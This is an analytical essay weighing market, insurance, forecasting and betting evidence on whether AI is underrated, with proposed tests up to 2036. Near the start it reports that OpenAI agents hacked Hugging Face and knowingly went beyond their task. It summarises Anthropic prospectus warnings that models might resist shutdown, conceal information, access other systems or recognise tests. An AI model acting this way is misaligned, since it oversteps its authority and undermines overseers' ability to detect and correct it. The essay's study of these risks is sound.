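OpenAI said on 21 July that its agents had hacked Hugging Face, according to Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk*. Headlines in 每日经济新闻's *费城半导体指数跌6%，报11114.65点* (2026) show the Philadelphia semiconductor index down 2% at points during trading on 24 and 27 July. But Investing News Network's review of the year does not mention the hack and attributes that month's falls to Kimi K3, a cheaper Chinese model that raised doubts about how many expensive chips developers would need.

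The most serious control failure of the year might, for good reasons, have had little effect on share prices. Neither OpenAI nor Hugging Face was publicly traded, and the agents did little lasting damage that a listed company would have to pay for. The important fact for a researcher was that hundreds of agents had knowingly gone beyond their task, but an investor in Nvidia could read the same report and reasonably leave next year's earnings forecast unchanged.

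On 18 August, the day OpenAI announced that it had paused some training, the semiconductor index was down about 6% during trading. The announcement may have caused the fall, but the headlines give no cause, and other news that day could also have moved the index.

The effect of GPT-6.1 Astra's shelving on share prices is no easier to isolate. The Wall Street Journal reported the decision on 28 September, the same day Reuters described the existential risks in Anthropic's draft prospectus. Six AI companies signed the White House accord the next day. Any fall was brief, since the Nasdaq still ended September with a modest gain for the quarter and Nvidia reached a record on 6 October. Investors might have seen the decision as lost revenue for OpenAI, an opening for its rivals or proof that its safeguards worked, and these interpretations would move different shares in different directions.

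Andrews and Farboodi dealt with this problem in the bond market by averaging over 30 model releases, so that unrelated news would tend to cancel out. There have been too few major safety events to do the same, and several happened within days of each other.

### What insurers are doing

Liability insurers have a more direct interest in harm to outsiders, because they pay when a customer has to compensate someone. Until recently, many ordinary business policies covered harm from AI because they didn't mention it. National Law Review's *Client Alert* calls this "silent AI" coverage and describes how insurers are removing it, limiting how much they will pay or moving it into separate agreements.

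In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office (ISO), which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced three optional exclusions for generative AI. The broadest removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury, a category that includes defamation (Jergler, 2026, *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*). Another removes cover only for personal and advertising injury, and the third applies to physical harm from products and completed work.

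By September, insurers had added ISO's exclusion to thousands of general liability policies, according to *ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies* (Rosanes, 2026). In November, *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026) found exclusions spreading to policies that cover professional mistakes. Some insurers want to go further. *The coverage gap*, from the newsletter aicentral, reports that WR Berkley proposed excluding claims from "any actual or alleged use" of AI, and that AIG asked for permission to exclude AI claims but said it had no immediate plans to do so.

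An insurer may exclude a risk only because too many customers could claim at once, even if it doesn't expect large losses. Suppose an insurer has 10,000 customers, each with a 1% chance a year of a $1 million claim. If the claims are independent, it pays about 100 a year, or $100 million, and very rarely more than 130. If all the customers use the same AI model and a single fault causes every claim, the insurer pays nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $10 billion in the other. The average cost is the same, but in the second case the insurer needs access to far more money.

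According to aicentral, Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon told the Financial Times that insurers could bear a loss of $400 million or $500 million at one company, but not thousands of simultaneous claims after a failure in a widely used model.

The best-known AI liability claims so far have little to do with agents escaping human control. Wolf River Electric, a solar company in Minnesota, is seeking more than $110 million from Google because an AI search summary falsely said that the state had sued it. Air Canada had to honour a discount that its chatbot invented. Insurers' AI exclusions are therefore mainly evidence that they find AI liability hard to predict, and only weak evidence about rogue agents.

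The law firm Jones Day wrote in *A-Eye” On Coverage* (2026) that traditional policies still covered many AI losses, but that insurers were trying to sell AI policies separately, much as they had done with pollution and cyberattacks. *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says* (Saini, 2026) reports that John Doyle, the head of the insurance broker Marsh, warned that a broad exclusion could cause "real confusion and uncertainty".

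The price of the new policies would be more informative than their existence. To expect a profit from charging $20,000 a year for $1 million of cover against unauthorized actions by AI agents, an insurer would have to expect to pay out less than 2% of the maximum each year. Public figures for such premiums are hard to find, and the premiums would not reflect any harm above the policy's limit.

### Risks in Anthropic's prospectus

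Anthropic's public prospectus devotes 93 of its 335 pages to risks. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* quotes Jay Ritter, an expert on stock market listings, saying that long lists of risks are normal. SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, listed its risks in about 38 pages.

Some of Anthropic's warnings are directly about losing control of its models, which might resist being shut down, conceal information or gain access to other companies' systems. The models might also recognize when they are being tested, which would limit what the tests can show. Models that help build their successors could pass on flaws that are hard to detect, and new models might arrive faster than Anthropic can evaluate them.

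The prospectus also warns investors that a serious incident at any leading AI company could lead to public backlash and sweeping regulation that hurts Anthropic, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. Because rivals would share the damage, no company bears the full cost of its own carelessness. If an incident led to rules that cost the industry $100 billion, a company with a fifth of the industry's profits might lose only $20 billion, and its rivals would lose the rest.

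Pauses are a separate risk. Wang and Soni report that Anthropic's revenue depends on customers using its newest models, and that the company considers a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of releases necessary to stay at the frontier. As thezvi reads it, Anthropic will slow down only if the whole industry does. If Anthropic paused alone, customers could move to a rival's newer model, but they would have less reason to leave if every company paused.

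Anthropic warns that the entire insurance industry may lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident. IT Masters Mag's *IPO de Anthropic* adds that Anthropic may be unable to get some kinds of insurance at a reasonable price, or at all.

Investors had access to these warnings and still paid more for the shares than Anthropic had planned to ask. They may have thought a disaster unlikely, or expected other people to suffer most of the harm. Anthropic's bonds are slightly more informative, because their buyers gain little from success and care mainly about bankruptcy. In late October its junior debt yielded about 8.5%, according to thezvi, compared with roughly 5% on ten-year Treasuries. If the whole difference compensated buyers for the chance of losing everything, that chance would be about 3% a year. That figure would include bankruptcy from any cause, such as losing customers to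 a cheaper model, but not extinction, which would make the Treasuries worthless too.

### When better control lowers the price

Suppose a new law requires months of safety testing before each model's release, so developers buy chips more slowly. If investors require a 10% return and the slowdown cuts a chip maker's expected long-term growth from 6% to 5% a year, its shares lose a fifth of their value, even though no AI model has become less capable.

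Greater capability could even cause AI shares to fall. An agent that is better at breaking into computer systems strengthens the case for testing and restrictions. If shares drop after such news because investors worry that governments will take the technology more seriously, a sceptic may wrongly conclude that it was overhyped.

The share price movements on 14 September fit this interpretation, but some of them would also fit a loss of faith in AI. If investors thought AI was weaker than they had believed, chip makers would fall and software companies would rise, because weaker AI needs fewer chips and threatens less software. But cybersecurity shares rose by 12% to 14%, which dpa-AFX attributes to worries about the pace of AI development. Investors who had decided that AI agents were mostly hype would have had little reason to expect more spending on defenses against them. One day's trading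 in three companies is weak evidence, but it suggests that investors feared capable AI.

Stricter rules could also make the leading developers more valuable. Gil Luria of the investment firm D.A. Davidson told the Los Angeles Times that Anthropic and OpenAI were now large enough to encourage regulation and shape it to keep out competitors. An industry-wide pause might also let them spend less on training while they kept selling their existing models. Chip makers would then sell fewer chips, so their shares can fall on news that helps their largest customers. Neither developer had listed its shares by 14 September, so there were no share prices that directly reflected whether investors expected them to gain or lose from a slowdown.

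## What evidence would settle it by 2036

Several people who disagree about AI have bet money on who is right. They had to agree in advance on what would prove one of them wrong, so their bets are a useful guide to what evidence could settle the dispute.

### Bets on capability

*Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, by Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage, lists ten tasks that AI may be able to do by then, including following the plot of a new film, writing legal briefs without inventing cases and making a Nobel-caliber discovery. If a panel of judges finds that AI can do at least eight, Marcus will give $2,000 to a charity Brundage chooses. Otherwise, Brundage will give $20,000 to a charity Marcus chooses.

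At those stakes, Brundage needed a better than 91% chance of winning to expect a gain. In January 2025, early forecasts on Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave him a 17% chance. But both men promised to donate their stakes whoever wins. The result decides only who chooses the charities, so the bet's odds are weaker evidence of Brundage's confidence than they seem.

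Three of the tasks are a Pulitzer-caliber book, an Oscar-caliber screenplay and the Nobel-caliber discovery, so Brundage can't win unless AI manages at least one of them. He could lose because no model writes great novels, which matters little to chip makers' profits. A win would show that AI has remarkable breadth, but perhaps not at a useful price, because the judges can count a task as feasible even if it takes $1 million of computing and ten weeks of someone's work.

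The economist Bryan Caplan has nearly conceded an easier bet. After ChatGPT earned a D on his labour economics midterm, Caplan bet Matthew Barnett, then at Epoch AI, $500 at even odds. Under the terms in *AI Bet!*, Caplan will give his six most recent midterms to an AI system of Barnett's choice by 30 January 2029, and Barnett wins if it gets an A on at least five.

Three months later, GPT-4 got an A on the original exam, as Caplan reported in *GPT Retakes My Midterm and Gets an A*. He suspected that the model had seen his blog post about the questions. But that autumn it scored 74 out of 90 on a new exam, where 50 was enough for an A, according to *GPT-4 Takes a New Midterm and Gets an A*. In *Explosive Growth Bet*, Caplan admits that Barnett "seems likely to beat me". The result is good evidence that a confident sceptic misjudged how fast AI would learn to pass exams, but it has little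 bearing on how well AI does a job.

### Bets on growth

The economists Erik Brynjolfsson and Robert Gordon have a bet on how fast American productivity will grow. According to *AI-driven Productivity Growth Is Here. And It's Just Getting Started*, Brynjolfsson wins if output per hour in private business outside farming grows by an average of more than 1.8% a year from the start of 2020 to the end of 2029. Gordon considered that unlikely because growth in the 2010s had averaged only 1.1%, though Syverson (2026) puts that average at about 1.5%.

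Brynjolfsson is ahead. Productivity has grown by 2.2% a year since the end of 2019, according to The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026), so he would win with growth of about 1% a year from now on. In August, 14 forecasters on Metaculus' *Will Private Nonfarm business productivity growth average over 1.8 percent per year* gave him a 66% chance of winning.

A win for Brynjolfsson would show that productivity growth sped up, but not that AI was the reason. His colleague Daniel Rock thinks the AI in today's statistics is mostly the machine learning of the 2010s, and that generative AI is too new to show up in them. Heavy investment can also raise output per hour for a while. RAND, an American research organization, warns that such a surge can be misleading about the economy's long-term path.

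An August 2026 bet on explosive growth has much higher stakes. The philosopher William MacAskill, Samuel Albanie and Tom Cohen put up $60,000 against $240,000 from the economist Benjamin Moll and Andrew Ho. Under the terms of *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), MacAskill's side wins if real US GDP per person in any quarter up to the end of 2033 is at least 15% above its previous peak, which must be at least a year old. An ordinary recovery from a recession therefore doesn't count. If output per person fell by 10% and then grew by 17% in a year, it would be only about 5% above the old peak.

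The stakes of the bet imply a 20% chance of explosive growth. If it happens, few people will still call AI overrated. But AI might have been underrated even if MacAskill's side loses, because growth of 10% a year would exceed almost every forecast and still be too slow to win the bet.

Caplan and Barnett have a similar bet, running until 2043, on whether world output will rise 30% above its previous yearly peak. Caplan expects building permits and other political obstacles to prevent it. They staked shares instead of dollars because Caplan's $2,000 would be trivial if Barnett were right.

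### Bets on crashes and catastrophes

A bet with badly chosen conditions can become useless. In May 2025, Remmelt and Abramovitch staked $5,000 against $25,000 on an AI market crash by the end of 2026 (*Our bet on whether the AI market will crash*, 2025). They defined a crash as two of three events: annual revenue below $1.6 billion at OpenAI, annual revenue below $400 million at Anthropic, or quarterly data center revenue below $8.5 billion at Nvidia. OpenAI and Anthropic soon earned too much for either of their conditions to be met, so Remmelt, who bet on a crash, had effectively lost before many AI shares fell by a third or more in the autumn of 2026.

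The writer Freddie deBoer made a different mistake when he offered to bet that the economy would stay normal until February 2029. He wins only if every condition on a list holds, which is partly why Kling, in *AI and the Economy*, gives him about a 60% chance. Ten independent conditions that are each 95% likely have only about a 60% chance of all holding. One of deBoer's conditions is that no occupation in the official statistics loses half its jobs, which could happen to a tiny occupation for trivial reasons.

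People can bet on extinction if the optimist pays first. In *Another End-of-the-World Bet*, Caplan gives Greg Colburn $250, and Colburn will repay $500, adjusted for inflation, if the world hasn't ended by 1 January 2030. Ignoring the benefit of having the money early, Colburn's side of the bet is attractive only to someone who thinks the chance of the world ending by then is above 50%. Survival to 2030 will count heavily against that forecast but hardly at all against a forecast of a 10% chance by 2050. Evidence about control therefore has to come from less extreme events.

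### What economists expect if AI progress is fast

Between October 2025 and February 2026, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, asked 69 economists and three other groups how fast the American economy would grow. They also asked for a forecast that assumed "rapid" AI progress, in which AI by 2030 surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks, as cheaply and reliably as people do them. The table gives each group's median forecast of yearly GDP growth:

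| Group | 2025–2029 | 2025–2029 with rapid AI progress | 2045–2049 | 2045–2049 with rapid AI progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| AI experts | 2.5% | 3.7% | 3.0% | 5.3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 3.7% | 2.5% | 4.0% |
| General public | 2.4% | 3.5% | 2.8% | 4.5% |

On average, the economists gave rapid progress a 14% chance. Even if it happens, their median 80% range for annual growth in the late 2040s is 1% to 7%. Many expect the benefits to take decades to spread, and some expect an ageing population, trade wars or shortages of power and chips to offset them. Still, annual growth of 3.5% instead of 2.5% would make the economy 25% larger in 2050.

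These forecasts are far below the odds in Moll's bet. In the rapid scenario, the economists' typical forecast gives a 10% chance of growth above 5.5% a year before 2030. The scenario itself has a 14% chance, so the combined probability is about 1.4%. MacAskill's side needs a 20% chance of a 15% rise, though it has until 2033 and needs only one such year.

Karger and colleagues also found that experts disagree more about what highly capable AI would do to the economy than about how soon it will arrive. Two economists could therefore accept the same METR result in 2031 and still disagree about economic growth.

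### A test for each link

In the table below, "underrated" means that AI achieves more than most people expected in late 2026, and "overrated" means that it achieves less. For the two control tests, the terms mean that the danger is greater or smaller than most people expected. Thresholds marked with a dagger are based on judgment because no suitable published forecast or target exists. Thresholds with no year apply to both 2031 and 2036.

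| Test and publisher | Latest value | Favours "underrated" | Favours "overrated" | Main confounder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% time horizon (METR) | 3.1 hours, May 2026 | 2031: 2,000 hours†; 2036: probably saturated | 2031: under 40 hours†; 2036: probably saturated | Tasks are tidier than real work |
| Length of real research tasks with 80% success (OpenAI data) | About 16 minutes, October 2026 | 2031: 40 hours†; 2036: 2,000 hours† | 2031: under 4 hours†; 2036: under 40 hours† | Staff choose which tasks to hand over |
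| Yearly labour productivity growth from 2027 (US Bureau of Labor Statistics) | 2.2% since 2019 | 2.9% or more | 1.4% or less | Investment surges |
| Yearly total factor productivity growth from 2027 (same bureau) | About 1% | 2.0% or more | 0.8% or less | Investment missing from the statistics |
| AI revenue minus running costs, as a share of the equipment's value (company accounts) | No full figure; OpenAI and Anthropic sell $108 billion a year | 40% or more | Under 25% | Circular deals |
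| Free cash flow of the five largest builders (company accounts) | −$14 billion, first nine months of 2026 | 2031: positive since 2029; 2036: past spending repaid with 10% a year† | 2031: positive only after deep capex cuts, or still negative†; 2036: spending not repaid† | Profits from older businesses |
| Ten-year real yield (US Treasury) | At most about 3% | Above 5% | Below 1.6%† | Government borrowing |
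| Unauthorized actions per million agent tasks (developers) | Unknown | Rate falls more slowly than use grows† | Rate falls faster than use grows† | Disclosure policies |
| Time until staff notice a serious case (developers) | Minutes to months | Usually days or more† | Usually within 30 minutes | Undiscovered cases |

The thresholds for labour productivity come from two official forecasts reported in American Action Forum's *The Daily Dish*. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which advises Congress, expects growth of 1.4% a year, while the president's budget assumes 2.9%. The thresholds for total factor productivity come from Karger and colleagues, who give 2.0% as the economists' forecast with rapid AI progress and 0.8% as the CBO's forecast.

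The revenue thresholds come from Wachter and Wachter, who put user cost at 40% and depreciation alone at 25%. S&P Global expects the builders' cash flow to recover in 2029. A real yield of 5% would be higher than any rate in Chow and colleagues' data. The 30-minute figure is OpenAI's own goal for alerting staff.

Both capability tests allow for slower progress than in 2026. METR's 80% horizon would pass 2,000 hours, about a working year, by the end of 2031 even if it doubled only every seven months. On the real research tasks, the horizon would have to double about every nine months to go from Naam's calculated starting point of 16 minutes to 40 hours by 2031. A result under four hours would mean each doubling took more than 16 months.

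### How far one result should change a person's mind

A result is informative if it is much more likely on one view than on the other. Suppose someone starts with even odds between "underrated" and "overrated", and that a certain result has a 60% chance of happening if AI is underrated and a 20% chance if it is overrated. The rule for updating is:

new odds = old odds × (chance of the result on one view / chance on the other)

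The probability of "underrated" becomes 75% (odds of 3 to 1) if the result occurs and 33% (odds of 1 to 2) if it does not.

By this standard, five years of economic growth are a weak test. The economists surveyed by Karger and colleagues collectively predicted, with 80% confidence, yearly growth up to 2030 of between 1.2% and 6.4% if AI progresses rapidly, and between 0.7% and 4.6% without that assumption. If both sets of forecasts follow a bell curve, growth of 4% a year is only about 1.1 times as likely in the rapid case, so seeing it should barely change the mind of someone who thought rapid progress as likely as not. Growth of 5% is about twice as likely in the rapid case.

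Two independent results that each favour "underrated" by 3 to 1 would together favour it by 9 to 1. But AI revenue, labour productivity and chip makers' profits are not independent, because all three can rise when companies keep building data centers. Suppose this boom has a 60% chance of continuing if AI is underrated and a 20% chance if it is overrated, and that during a boom, labour productivity growth has a 90% chance of speeding up in the first case and an 80% chance in the second. A continued boom would then favour "underrated" by 3 to 1, and faster productivity growth would raise that only to about 3.4 to 1 (3 × 90/80).

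A sceptic could make the same mistake in a slump. Higher borrowing costs could reduce share prices, construction and Nvidia's sales in the same quarter, and the sceptic might count these as three separate failures of AI. Agents' success at real research tasks and the time staff take to notice unauthorized actions depend much less on whether investment is booming, so they add more new information.

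### Results that would leave the question open

Kinniment and colleagues warned in November that AI models' research-related capabilities were becoming harder to measure. If one side predicts a time horizon of 40 hours and the other predicts 400, a result of "at least 16 hours" is consistent with both. Harder tasks help only if both sides agree on what kind to include. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* predicts that by the end of 2026 AI will complete some software tasks that take people years or decades, with 50% reliability. At 90% reliability, it predicts a horizon of only hours or days for the same kind of task. These tasks are easy to verify and need few new ideas, so either number could mislead someone who is thinking of ordinary office work.

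A long pause in AI development would also make several tests hard to interpret. If the time horizon would otherwise double every four months, two years without new models would leave it 64 times shorter than the trend implied. That shortfall would not show that the technology had reached its limits, but MacAskill's side could still lose its bet because the terms make no exception for a pause. A fairer comparison would count only the months when companies were free to train new models. But if a pause followed a serious incident, the incident would still be evidence about control.

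War or inflation could move asset prices for reasons largely unrelated to AI. If consumer prices rose by 4% a year for ten years, a share would have to gain 48% to keep its real value. A war that interrupted chip production in Asia could ruin companies that were waiting for chips and enrich those that already had them, without changing what any model can do. Inflation-protected bonds and comparisons with other shares remove only part of this problem, because a war would affect some companies more than others.

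AI could also make people better off without raising GDP. If a family replaces $1,000 of legal advice with a $20 subscription, it spends $980 less. Official statistics record a gain in output only if statisticians treat the two as the same service at a lower price. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a summary of the Karger survey, reports that some respondents who expected fast growth questioned whether American GDP would still be a relevant measure, or whether it would include economic activity in space.

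### What five years can show and what needs ten

By 2031 most of the chips that companies bought in 2026 will be at the end of their useful lives, so the companies will know whether the chips earned back their cost. The bets on Marcus's tasks, Caplan's exams and Brynjolfsson's forecast will also be over. The control tests could produce an answer within a year or two if developers published how many tasks their agents perform, how many unauthorized actions they take and how long those actions last.

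National productivity data will take longer to settle the question because growth varies so much from year to year and past figures get revised. Marketplace's *Economists are betting on an AI productivity boom* (2025) gave growth of 2.7% for 2024, but in November 2026 the Bureau of Labor Statistics raised its figure to 3.2%, according to Parkiet's *W USA zmniejsza się presja inflacyjna związana z płacami* (2026). That half-point difference is about seven times the yearly gain Acemoglu expects from AI.

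If chance events typically push annual growth 1.5 percentage points above or below its trend, and each year is independent, the typical error is about 0.67 points in a five-year average and 0.47 in a ten-year average. Five years of data could therefore distinguish reasonably well between the CBO's 1.4% and the administration's 2.9%. An effect stands out clearly when it is twice the typical error, which would take about 20 years for Aghion and Bunel's estimate of 0.68 points from AI and about 1,800 years for Acemoglu's 0.07. National statistics won't settle the disagreement between these two estimates by 2036, so economists will need experiments and data from individual firms.

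The price of AI shares also takes a long time to judge. A high share price in 2031 might only mean that investors had become overexcited again. The cash a company has paid out is more reliable evidence, but it arrives slowly. If investors require a 10% return and the payments stay constant, the first five years account for 38% of a share's value and the first ten for 61%. If the payments grow by 6% a year, the first ten years account for only 31%, so most of the value still depends on payments after 2036.

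The real yield on a ten-year bond from late 2026 partly reflects the growth that investors expected through late 2036, when economists will be able to compare those expectations with actual growth. If the economy grew by 10% a year for most of that time, investors greatly underestimated growth. If growth stayed near 2%, their low expectations for the decade were about right, though that would not show whether they were right about the 2040s.
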